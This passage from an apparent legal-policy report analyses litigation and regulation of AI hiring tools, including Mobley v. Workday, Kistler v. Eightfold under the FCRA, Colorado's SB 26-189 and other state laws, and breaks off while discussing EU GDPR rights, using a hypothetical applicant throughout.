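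Workday also argues that, for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 members, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Finally, Workday says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

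The employer comparison is weaker than it looks, because most applications fail at any employer and reports of rejection will be common whether or not a tool is biased. Suppose an employer with the feature off interviews 10% of both younger and older applicants, while one with the feature on interviews 10% of younger applicants and 6% of older ones. The second employer's impact ratio is 0.60, a serious disparity, yet 90% of older applicants at the first employer and 94% at the second would be rejected or hear nothing. An expert needs the success rates of both age groups at both kinds of employer to detect the difference.

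But the comparison does weaken the plaintiffs' original inference. If about 80% of the employers that rejected these people had none of the features switched on, then most of the rejections had nothing to do with the features, however suspicious they seemed to the applicants. However, many members applied to a large number of employers. Someone who applied to ten of these employers at random would have had about an 87% chance of reaching at least one that used a feature, although that employer may not have used it for her job.

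There are records of whether her application was scored. Workday acknowledged in 2025 that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up an applicant's skills match. Proof is therefore lacking partly because the plaintiffs do not hold these records. The way their lawyers have run the case may also have contributed, since Judge Lin said in January 2026 that the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel".

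The lack of age data is the most serious difficulty for the collective, though the race and sex claims do not depend on it. Without ages, nobody can calculate a selection rate for people over 40, let alone show that the software caused a gap. In 2025, Judge Lin suggested that the parties could use graduation years as a proxy for age when deciding whom to notify. An expert could perhaps use them the same way, but older applicants often omit these dates, as some of the plaintiffs did, and those who do may fare differently from those who don't.

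Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She does not have to decide then whether the software discriminates. If she refuses to certify the classes and breaks up the collective, Mobley and the others can continue individually. But each would need expensive statistical evidence to pursue a claim over a few rejections, so most are unlikely to try.

### The federal campaign against disparate impact

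The case has moved forward, but the federal government has turned against disparate impact, the doctrine behind it. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact enforcement. When the EEOC supported Mobley, it cited its own guidance on AI and adverse impact, but it later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In September 2025 the agency told its staff to close every disparate-impact investigation.

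One of those investigations concerned a complaint by Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, that Amazon's quotas left no time for toilet breaks and that this was harder on women. She sued the EEOC for dropping her case. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington ruled that she had no standing to challenge how the agency uses its investigators, and suggested that she sue Amazon instead.

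On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion against the federal selection guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. The department argues that such rules push employers towards racial balancing. An employer that faces an investigation whenever a ratio falls below 0.80 can easily avoid one by choosing people by race until the ratio rises. That would be intentional discrimination, which the same law forbids.

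The worry has some basis in case law. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had done well. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against those who had passed.

But the argument is stronger against a fixed numerical threshold than against disparate-impact law as a whole. The second step of the test lets an employer keep a practice with unequal results if it can show that the job requires it. Title VII also forbids employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race. An employer with a low ratio can validate its tool, drop a requirement that the job does not need, or look for a tool that predicts performance equally well with a smaller gap, and none of these involves choosing anyone by race. The objection is strongest when validation costs more than following an unstated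 quota, as may well be the case for small employers.

Fourteen state attorneys general disagreed in a September 2026 reply. States have their own discrimination laws, which a federal opinion cannot repeal. California's law, for example, now supports much of the case against Workday.

The Justice Department's opinion binds federal agencies at most, and judges do not have to follow it. Private applicants can still sue because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and that provision stands unless Congress repeals it or the Supreme Court strikes it down. An applicant first files a charge with the EEOC. The agency can close the charge without investigating, but once it issues a right-to-sue letter, she can go to court, as Maatman and colleagues explain.

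She loses the EEOC as an investigator. The agency can demand applicant records from an employer before any lawsuit begins, and Mobley's lawyers have spent years trying to obtain such records.

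## Kistler v. Eightfold: is a match score a consumer report?

On 20 January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed a class action in a California state court against Eightfold AI, a hiring-software vendor with more than 100 customers, including Microsoft, PayPal and Starbucks. They argue that Eightfold compiles reports on applicants much as a credit bureau does. If it does, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 entitles an applicant to see her report and correct it before an employer rejects her because of it. The plaintiffs do not claim that Eightfold's algorithm is biased, as National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) points out, so they need no statistics about other applicants.

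The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Sagafi, Aaronson, McNerney and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two women applied. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal in December 2025, through web pages with Eightfold's name in the address. She got no interview. Bhaumik applied to Microsoft for a job managing responsible-AI projects and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither woman has to prove that a score caused her rejection, because on their theory Eightfold broke the Act by supplying reports without the required safeguards.

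### How Eightfold scores an applicant

The complaint reconstructs the scoring from Eightfold's marketing and engineering posts. A language model first compares the job description with the applicant's résumé. The software then calculates how much her skills overlap with the job's, how well her past and predicted future job titles fit, and how closely her former employers resemble the hiring company. It also estimates how likely she is to join such a company, and compares her with the hiring manager and with high performers who have held the job. A final model, which Eightfold trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs, combines these results into a Match Score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps.

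The main factual dispute is over where Eightfold gets its data on each applicant. According to the complaint, Eightfold's privacy policy covers professional data from sites such as LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow. The plaintiffs also believe that Eightfold collected their social media profiles, location data and device activity, but offer no direct evidence. Eightfold denied this in a statement quoted by Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, saying that it does "not scrape social media and the like". It says it works with data that candidates share intentionally or that its customers provide.

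The allegation about professional sites has better support because it rests on Eightfold's own privacy policy. But the policy only lists what the company may collect, and does not prove that Eightfold added anything to what Kistler or Bhaumik submitted. Neither woman has seen her profile, so they can hardly be more specific.

### An applicant with the wrong degree

Suppose Ana has a statistics degree and applies for an analyst job. The vendor has confused her with someone of the same name, so her profile lists a history degree. She scores 2.5 instead of 4, and the recruiter opens only applications that score 4 or more. Today she would probably hear nothing or get a standard rejection. If the score is a consumer report, the employer and the vendor have to take several steps that give her a chance to find the mistake.

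Before obtaining a report, the employer has to tell Ana about it in a separate, clearly worded document and get her written authorisation. She could refuse, though the employer might then drop her application. She does not know about the error yet, but she can ask the vendor for the information in her report and its sources. California's parallel law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, makes this easier because the employer's document must also name the company supplying the report and give its contact details.

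The employer must also certify to the vendor that it has done this, that it will follow the rules on notice and disputes, and that it will not use the report to violate equal-opportunity law. Ana never sees this certification, but the lawsuit depends on it. Most duties towards applicants fall on employers, but the Act forbids the vendor to provide a report until it has the employer's certification. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold never obtained these certifications, which is why they can sue Eightfold without suing PayPal or Microsoft.

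If the employer intends to reject Ana because of the report, it first has to notify her and give her a copy and a description of her rights. This step is the most valuable for Ana because she can now see the history degree. She sends the vendor her diploma, and the vendor has to investigate, correct the report if she is right, and notify the employer. With the right degree she scores 4, and the recruiter reads her application. If the employer rejects her anyway, it has to send a final notice, so she at least knows it has made a decision.

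The correction is useful to Ana even if she doesn't get this job. The complaint alleges that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it when they apply for other positions. One wrong degree could therefore lower her score at multiple employers, and she would have no way of knowing why.

The procedure would not always save her application. The Act makes the employer pause before rejecting her, but the steps in the complaint do not require the employer to keep the job open until the vendor finishes investigating, so she might get the error corrected after someone else has started work.

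It is also unclear when an employer that uses a ranked list has taken an adverse decision. The plaintiffs count a low ranking as one. But the score is part of what they call the report, and an employer can't send Ana a copy of a report before the score in it exists. A more workable rule would be that the employer decides when it closes her application. Even then, an employer that reads the top 20 of 500 applications and rejects the rest because of their scores would have to send 480 people a copy first. Software could send the copies cheaply, but if one recipient in 20 disputed something, the vendor would have 24 disputes to investigate for a single vacancy. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), warns that the work could be substantial. The actual number of disputes would depend on how many profiles contain errors, and there is no public figure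 for that.

### Does the 1970 definition fit?

The Act defines a consumer report as information that a consumer reporting agency communicates about, among other things, a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". The information qualifies only if the recipient uses it, or is expected to use it, as a factor in deciding the person's eligibility for credit, insurance or employment. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, normally for a fee, to furnish such reports to third parties.

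The plaintiffs say Eightfold fits every part of this. It gathers information from outside the application, evaluates it, and sells the result to employers that use it to decide whom to consider. Its privacy policy covers inferences about an applicant's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes, which are easier to describe as personal characteristics than a list of programming languages is. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) also mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert".

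They also rely on the Act's history. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill, told the Senate about a company that kept files on 45 million people. The files covered drinking and adultery, and the information came largely from conversations with neighbours. In the 1970 debate, a speaker feared that computers would reduce a person's character to "blips" in a machine and make him unemployable. This history is good evidence that Congress did not mean to exempt computers, but it is weaker evidence about Eightfold, because the files that worried Proxmire contained gossip that people had never submitted to anyone, whereas applicants write and send in their own résumés.

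Eightfold builds its defence on that difference. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act does not cover software that analyses information consumers provide for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). It says employers integrate the software into their own HR systems. In its July reply, the company called the Act a lasting solution, "just to a different problem", and denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

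The internal-use argument has some force. An employer that built the same model and ran it on its own applications would not be furnishing a report to a third party, and it isn't obvious that renting the model should change this. However, the argument could hurt a vendor in discrimination cases, because the more its software looks like part of the employer's own decision-making, the easier it becomes to sue the vendor as the employer's agent. Mobley is suing Workday on this theory.

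Much should depend on what the software adds to the application. If it only compares Ana's résumé with the job description, Eightfold's account fits well, and Ana already knows every fact about herself that went into the score. If it adds a degree from a public profile she never submitted, the plaintiffs' account fits better, because false information can then reach the employer without her knowledge.

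A tool that reads only Ana's résumé, but learned its scoring from other employers' applicants, is harder to classify. Treating it as a reporting agency would bring most learned scores from vendors under the Act. It would also help applicants less, because Ana could check only the facts she had written herself and any errors the tool made in parsing them.

Eightfold might also claim an exemption for information that concerns only transactions or experiences between the consumer and whoever makes the report, such as a former employer's description of its own dealings with a worker. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) raises this as a possible defence, but it looks difficult for a vendor that uses any outside facts.

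Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for Northern California, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled by September, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). If she lets the case continue, the plaintiffs will still have to prove what Eightfold collected and what it sent to employers.

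### The Bureau's withdrawn circular

The plaintiffs' reading briefly had official support. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers the Act, published a circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores for employment decisions. The Bureau wrote that a company could count as assembling or evaluating consumer information if it collected people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers, or if it generated scores with data from public sources or other employers. On this reading, a vendor could meet that part of the definition even if it added no outside facts about the applicant.

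The Trump administration withdrew the circular in May 2025, as FindLaw reports, eight months before Kistler and Bhaumik sued. Epstein Becker Green notes that withdrawing guidance does not change the statute, so the judge can still adopt the Bureau's reasoning if she finds it convincing. But she has less reason to give it special weight. The EEOC's view on age claims, which helped persuade Judge Lin in *Mobley*, was longstanding, whereas the Bureau announced its position in 2024 and abandoned it the next year.

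The withdrawal may matter more for the amount of money at stake. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, without proof of financial loss. A class of a million applicants with one violation each could claim between $100 million and $1 billion. To show that Eightfold acted wilfully, the complaint cites the circular as guidance that the company knew or should have known about. Yet the applications that the complaint describes in detail date from July 2025 or later, when the circular was no longer in force. Eightfold can argue that it had reason to think the Act did not apply. The plaintiffs can answer that the statute's wording had not changed, and that the Federal Trade Commission had warned sellers of background screening products in 2013 that new technology did not exempt them.

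### When every fact in the profile is correct

Suppose the vendor corrects Ana's degree and everything else in her profile is accurate, but she still scores 2.5. Her previous employers were charities, and the model gives higher scores to people from companies that resemble the bank she applied to. She has no error to dispute, and the Act would not require the bank to show that experience at similar companies makes someone a better analyst, or to have a person reconsider her application.

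A score can also be discriminatory even if the profile behind it is accurate. Eightfold says in its marketing that it trains on real outcomes, such as which candidates got interviews, offers or jobs. Like Dayforce's grades, its scores could therefore reflect recruiters' past habits. The employer's promise to obey equal-opportunity law does little to prevent this, because an employer can make it in good faith without comparing the scores of men and women.

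The Act requires reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of the information in a report. An applicant could argue that this duty covers the score as well as the facts behind it. But a prediction that she has a moderate chance of success is not simply true or false, as a statement that she has a degree would be. Only a validity study could test such predictions, and a single applicant has no means of conducting one.

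The right to a copy could still help applicants who suspect discrimination. Thousands of applicants could pool their scores and compare them by age, race or sex without the vendor's records, which the plaintiffs in *Mobley* have struggled to get. The comparison would be rough, because rejected applicants would be more likely to come forward and the scores would be for different jobs. But it could give a lawyer or regulator grounds to demand the full data.

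## Colorado's replaced AI law and candidate rights in other US states

Colorado has passed two laws on software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The first, SB 24-205 of 2024, required companies to take reasonable care that their software did not discriminate, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces it from 1 January 2027. Unlike New York City's bias-audit law, the new act gives rejected applicants an explanation and a way to contest the decision, but it does not require anyone to test the software.

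### What Colorado dropped

Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, describes the 2024 act as the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. The duty was to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact between protected groups. Employers also had to run a risk-management programme and write impact assessments covering a tool's purpose, data and discrimination risks.

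The signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no duty of reasonable care, although some online summaries wrongly say that the duty remains. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, lists the duty among the omissions, along with the risk programmes and impact assessments. The new law keeps the notices, explanations, correction and human review, though in a different form.

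The new act requires a vendor to tell employers its tool's purpose, the kinds of data it was trained on, its known limitations, and how to monitor it and review its results. However, a vendor that has never tested its tool for bias may have no known bias to report. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law asked in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) whether vendors should have to disclose their tests or state that they had done none.

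Vendors and employers must also keep records for three years, but only those needed to show that they complied with the act. An employer can comply without counting how many men and women its tool selected.

### Why the law changed

According to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, businesses feared that the 2024 act would be expensive, and many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid Colorado because of it. Taft describes the new act as the result of several years of negotiation between these critics and people who wanted more regulation. Meanwhile, the legislature postponed the start of the 2024 act to June 2026.

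The federal government then opposed the act too. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that singled out Colorado's act as "excessive State regulation" and directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, claiming the act was unconstitutional. The Justice Department intervened to support xAI, and Polis signed the replacement the following month.

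Given its timing, the lawsuit seems to have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the negotiations began long before it and no court had ruled against the act. More likely, the suit gave more leverage to people who already wanted a narrower law.

### When does a score "materially influence" a decision?

The new act covers a tool only if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The act excludes advertising, so a woman who never saw a job advertisement because an algorithm showed it mostly to men has no rights under it. It also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. An AI summary of an interview with no score or recommendation would therefore probably fall outside the act, even if the hiring manager read nothing else.

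The act does not define a trivial factor, and the attorney general's office offered two definitions in August. Under Standard 1, a factor was trivial only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even if other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor could count as trivial if other, independent information played a significantly larger role. If a résumé score made up 20% of an applicant's total and a work test and an interview made up 40% each, the act would cover the score under Standard 1, but under Standard 2 the employer could argue that the score was trivial.

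The office chose Standard 2 for its revised draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed this choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, but objected to how the draft applied the standard. The draft presumed that a tool had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the tool's output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confused correlation with causation, since a recruiter can agree with a tool for her own reasons.

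Crenshaw has a point. If a tool and a recruiter each independently reject 90% of applicants, they will still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But the employer could rebut the presumption with evidence and, unlike the applicant, knows how the recruiter decided. An applicant who had to prove the tool's influence herself would rarely succeed.

Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruitment newsletter, that Weiser adopted the rules on 19 November, though they were not yet final in early December. In the adopted text that Staney quotes, the presumption seems no longer to depend on agreement with the tool. It applies if the tool scores or ranks a person and the employer reviews the result before or during the decision. Disagreeing with the tool is now one way to rebut the presumption. Another is to show that the decision-maker analysed substantial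 other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so.

In one example in the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The rules presume that the scores influenced her, but her employer can probably rebut this with evidence of her review. The employer can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

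If the recruiter never opened an application, as with most rejected applicants, the employer has no review of it to offer as evidence. Applications the recruiter did read are harder to judge. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who called the software's recommendations unimportant still followed them, so a record of careful review does not prove that the score had no effect.

The act may also cover knockout questions, which New York City's law excludes. The act's definition of the technology includes any computation on personal data that produces a classification used in a decision, even without machine learning. Crenshaw asked the attorney general to confirm that fixed "if-then" rules are exempt, which suggests that businesses fear they are not.

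### A rejection in Denver

Ana, the statistician from the previous section whose profile wrongly lists a history degree, applies for an analyst job in Denver in January 2027. The error lowers her score to 2.5. The act protects her if she lives in Colorado, or if she lives elsewhere but the job is in Colorado and the employer does business there.

The employer must give the candidate clear notice that it uses such a tool and tell her how to find out more. A prominent link on the application page is enough. The notice does not have to describe what the tool assesses, and the act gives her no waiting period and no right to refuse. New York City's law requires employers to tell candidates more at this stage.

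If the employer rejects Ana on 1 February, it has 30 days, until 3 March, to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it. It must also explain her rights and how to request the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data the tool used. If the employer withholds a trade secret, it has to say so. If the Fair Credit Reporting Act applied to her score, it would serve her better here, because the employer would have to show her the report before rejecting her.

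The act does not expressly require the employer to give reasons. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required the employer to give the principal reasons, and a vague reference to internal standards would not have been enough. If a score was a principal reason, the employer would have had to disclose it and the data behind it. An employer that could not accurately explain how the tool influenced the decision would have broken the law. This standard would be hard to meet with language models, because the reasons they state can leave out what changed the result.

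But the draft also accepted explanations that would not help an applicant much. In one example, an employer tells a software developer that it denied her a promotion because of her performance evaluations and her technical test score. She learns which factors counted, but not how far short she fell or whether one good result would have been enough.

Ana can ask for the data the employer used and have factual errors corrected, such as the history degree. She cannot have her score of 2.5 corrected, because the act exempts opinions, predictions and scores. Under both the August and October drafts, she could at least see her score. Crenshaw objected that applicants could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. The concern is reasonable for fraud detection but seems weaker for hiring, because an applicant who learns which skills a job needs is not cheating.

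The August draft made correction more useful in two ways. If the employer had obtained the information about Ana's degree from another source and had no document to support it, her word would be enough to establish the error. She could also ask the employer to repeat the decision with the right degree, since correcting her file would not by itself get her an interview.

Finally, Ana can request human review. The act requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to change the decision, considers the available primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The adopted rules add that AI may not assist in the review. The August draft also called for the reviewer to be protected from pressure and retaliation by managers and, whenever feasible, to be someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. These conditions address several weaknesses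 that researchers found in ordinary human review, although nobody has tested whether they make reviewers more accurate.

### When an employer can refuse a review

An employer has to provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose it receives 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. If 2% of the 9,900 rejected applicants ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 99 hours. A large company could manage that, but a small one might argue that it could not.

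The August draft listed factors for deciding whether a review was reasonable, including its cost, the employer's size, the harm to the applicant and whether the decision was reversible. The employer had the burden of proving that a review was unreasonable. The draft presumed that review was reasonable after a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", and gave housing as its example. It did not specify whether a job counts as a basic human need. An employer could also argue that being rejected for one job among many openings is neither severe nor irreversible.

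Another example in the draft should worry applicants more. A shop's software rejects a customer for a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low, so she confirms the decision without reviewing the underlying evidence. If employers could do the same, an applicant rejected for a career gap might learn only that the tool penalises career gaps as intended. This fits badly with the act, which directs the reviewer to consider primary evidence. The draft allowed a fuller review where the tool might have considered the wrong factors, so it would help applicants to say in their requests that it did.

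Even a successful review may come too late. If Ana requests one on 3 March, the employer has ten days to confirm her request and until 17 April, 45 days after the request, to finish the review. That is 75 days after her rejection. The August draft told employers to suspend the rejection during the review "where possible", but an employer that has already hired someone will probably say that suspending it isn't possible.

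### Enforcement on two days a week

Ana cannot sue the company for failing to explain or review her rejection. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If he thinks the company can fix the violation, he must first send it a notice and give it 60 days to do so. He can skip the notice if the violation was knowing or repeated, and the notice requirement expires in 2030.

An employer that never sent Ana an explanation could therefore send one after the notice arrives and pay nothing. This is reasonable for a company that misunderstood a new law, and Ana still gets her explanation. But an employer that doubts anyone will complain has little reason to comply before a notice arrives.

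The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days' work a week. The year runs to June 2027, so the act will be in force for only half of it, and existing staff can help. Even so, that is very little for a law that also covers lending, housing, insurance and health care. New York City's experience suggests that an agency with few staff will depend on complaints, and that few people will make them. In Colorado, the explanation sent after a rejection could lead to more complaints by telling applicants that they have rights, but applicants whose employers ignore the law won't receive it.

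Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups, among others, still wanted more time to comply at the end of October. Crenshaw asked for a delay of at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general had said only that he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw notes that this statement does not bind him later. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups urged the attorney general to strengthen the rules.

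### Dividing the blame for discrimination

An applicant can still sue for discrimination under existing law. Both the vendor and the employer can be liable under Colorado's discrimination laws, and SB 26-189 requires courts to divide the fault between them. If a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the vendor 60% at fault, the vendor owes $60,000 and the employer $40,000. If the vendor goes bankrupt, the applicant cannot collect its share from the employer unless existing law makes each of them liable for the whole sum.

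Under the act, a vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, marketed, configured or contracted for. This gives vendors a reason to define the permitted uses narrowly in their contracts. But advertised uses also count, so a vendor that promises to find the best candidates will struggle to argue that it never meant employers to rank people with its tool.

The act also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. A large vendor cannot use its standard contract to pass its $60,000 on to a small employer, though either of them can buy insurance. The federal court in *Mobley* is still deciding when a vendor is liable for its customers' hiring. Colorado's act rests on the assumption that a vendor can be liable, but an applicant must still prove discrimination under the older laws.

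### Preventing harm or giving people a remedy

The 2024 act combined prevention with remedies, so Colorado did not have to give up prevention to offer remedies. How much it lost by doing so depends on the kind of mistake the software makes.

Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 200 qualified women because it penalises career gaps. If 5% of them request a review and the reviewer corrects every mistake, only ten get another chance. An employer that discovered the penalty in an impact assessment could remove it for all 200, including those who never suspected anything.

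However, an impact assessment would not catch Ana's wrong degree or a faulty transcript of one deaf applicant's interview, because a single error hardly changes a group's average. The people affected are the most likely to notice such errors, so it makes sense to give them a way to make corrections.

Critics of prevention also have good arguments. "Reasonable care" does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable, and a small company may not be able to afford an expert. Companies can treat an assessment as paperwork, just as some of New York's auditors technically complied with the law by using random scores. A duty to prevent disparities could encourage the racial balancing that the Justice Department fears.

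In hiring, preventing discrimination still seems more important than letting applicants contest decisions afterwards. Most applicants don't know how they compared with others, and many will not spend weeks contesting a rejection when they could apply elsewhere. This is a judgement about incentives rather than a finding. There is no evidence that the 2024 act's assessments would have reduced discrimination, because the act never took effect. Neither act requires an employer to show that its score predicts job performance.

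### Illinois, California and Connecticut

Other states have mostly added rules for screening tools to their existing discrimination or privacy laws.

| Law | Starts | What an applicant gets | Role of bias testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Notice, explanation, correction of facts, human review if commercially reasonable | None specified |
| Illinois, human rights law | January 2026 | Notice that the employer uses AI | None specified |
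| California, civil-rights regulations | October 2025 | A discrimination claim that expressly covers screening tools | Evidence for either side |
| California, privacy rules | January 2027 | Detailed notice, access to the output, sometimes an opt-out or appeal | Helps an employer qualify for the hiring exception |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Applicant notices from October 2027 | Notice, and an employer cannot use the tool as a defence | Evidence, but not decisive |

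Illinois makes it a civil-rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also notify applicants that they use AI, but the state withdrew its draft rules in June 2026, so employers have to decide what a good notice contains. Applicants learn that software is involved but get no explanation of their results.

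California's privacy rules offer candidates more than Colorado's law does, but they apply to fewer employers. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or data on at least 100,000 consumers or households. They also apply only when the tool replaces human decision-making. If a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision, the rules do not apply. Colorado's law has no size threshold, and it presumes that the score influenced the decision whenever the employer reviews it. A company that uses the same tool and the same careful recruiter in both states could therefore have no duties under California's privacy rules but have to produce evidence to avoid duties in Colorado.

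Where California's privacy rules do apply, the notice must explain which categories of information affect the output, how the employer uses that output and what happens to people who opt out. Applicants can also obtain their own output. Businesses generally have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. They need not offer either for a tool used solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This exception could leave many applicants without an opt-out or appeal, but it gives employers a reason to check both validity and bias, which Colorado's act does not.

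Connecticut's SB 5 stops employers from escaping discrimination claims by blaming the software. Some of the state's AI duties have already begun. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that, since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers' federally required notices of mass layoffs have had to disclose whether the layoffs involved AI.

### How much a bias test counts

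California's civil-rights regulations treat bias testing as relevant to both a discrimination claim and the defence. A court can consider whether the employer tested, how good, recent and broad the testing was, what the results were, and what the employer did about them. Connecticut likewise allows evidence of testing without making it decisive.

This position is sensible given the limits of fairness metrics. A good test result deserves some weight if the test used the employer's own applicants, its cutoff and the current version of the tool, and much less if it used old or pooled data.

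The rule also encourages employers to act on bad results. An employer that found a ratio of 0.70, dropped an unnecessary requirement and tested again is in a stronger position than one that did nothing about the result. But an employer that keeps its tests confidential, as Workday did, can hardly ask a court to give them weight.

Under Colorado's act, neither complying with the act nor using software to make the decision is a defence to a discrimination claim. An employer that sends compliant notices and reviews every request can still lose in court if its tool discriminates. The act does not mention bias testing as evidence.

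### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Federal law can override (pre-empt) state law, but a presidential order alone cannot repeal a state statute. Trump's December 2025 order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. To remove those laws, the administration needs an act of Congress or a court ruling in its favour. Neither seems to have happened by early December 2026. Staney's 3 December list of obstacles to enforcing Colorado's act includes no federal statute, and Zweifel-Keegan expects the Colorado and California rules to start on 1 January.

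The main obstacle is xAI's lawsuit. Staney writes that a court order in that case puts enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. xAI sued over the 2024 act, so it is unclear how far the order protects companies that break the new one, though both Staney and Mills treat enforcement of the new act as suspended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the case could also delay the start date. If the act takes effect during the hold, employers will owe Ana a notice and an explanation, but the only official who can enforce those duties will have to wait until the hold ends.

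Applicants can still sue for discrimination under Colorado's older laws despite the hold. If a court struck down or Congress overrode only the AI-specific rules, applicants in all four states could still sue under older discrimination laws, but they would lose the notices and explanations that might help them discover they have a claim.

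## Candidate rights in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Ana, the statistician whose profile wrongly lists a history degree, applies for an analyst job at a bank in Lyon. As before, the error lowers her score to 2.5, so no recruiter opens her application, and on 7 December 2026 she gets a standard rejection. She can already use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the EU's laws against discrimination. The AI Act of 2024 contains the rules written specifically for screening tools, but the EU has postponed most of them to December 2027.

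| Rule | Applies from | What it gives Ana |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | May 2018 | Notice, a copy of her data, and its source |
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Limits on fully automated rejection, and a person to appeal to |
| Equality directives | Already in force | A claim if the tool puts her group at an unjustified disadvantage |
| AI Act, bans | February 2025 | No emotion recognition in her interview |
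| AI Act, chatbot rule | August 2026 | Notice that an interviewer is software |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | December 2027 | Notice of the tool, which the vendor must have tested and documented |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably December 2027 | An explanation, even if a person made the decision |

### Asking the bank for her file

When Ana applied, Article 13 required the bank to tell her why it wanted her data, on what legal basis, who would receive it and how long it would keep it. If the vendor took her degree information from a public profile, Article 14 also entitles her to be told about that data and its source, normally within a month.

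Article 15 lets her request a copy of everything the bank holds about her. The bank has a month to reply, or three if the request is complex, and normally cannot charge a fee. She does not have to give a reason or show that software rejected her. The copy should include the score as well as the profile, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that even an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. She would then see the history degree and could have it corrected under Article 16.

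This right may come too late to help Ana. If she asks on the day of her rejection, the bank can wait until early January to reply, and by then someone else may have the job. She also has to think of asking, and a standard rejection gives her no reason to suspect a mistake in her file.

### Is a low score already a decision?

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or "similarly significant" effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Ana's rejection looks like a clear case, because nobody opened her application. A knockout question could count too, since the article covers any automated processing, not just learned scores. The ICO takes a different view in the UK.

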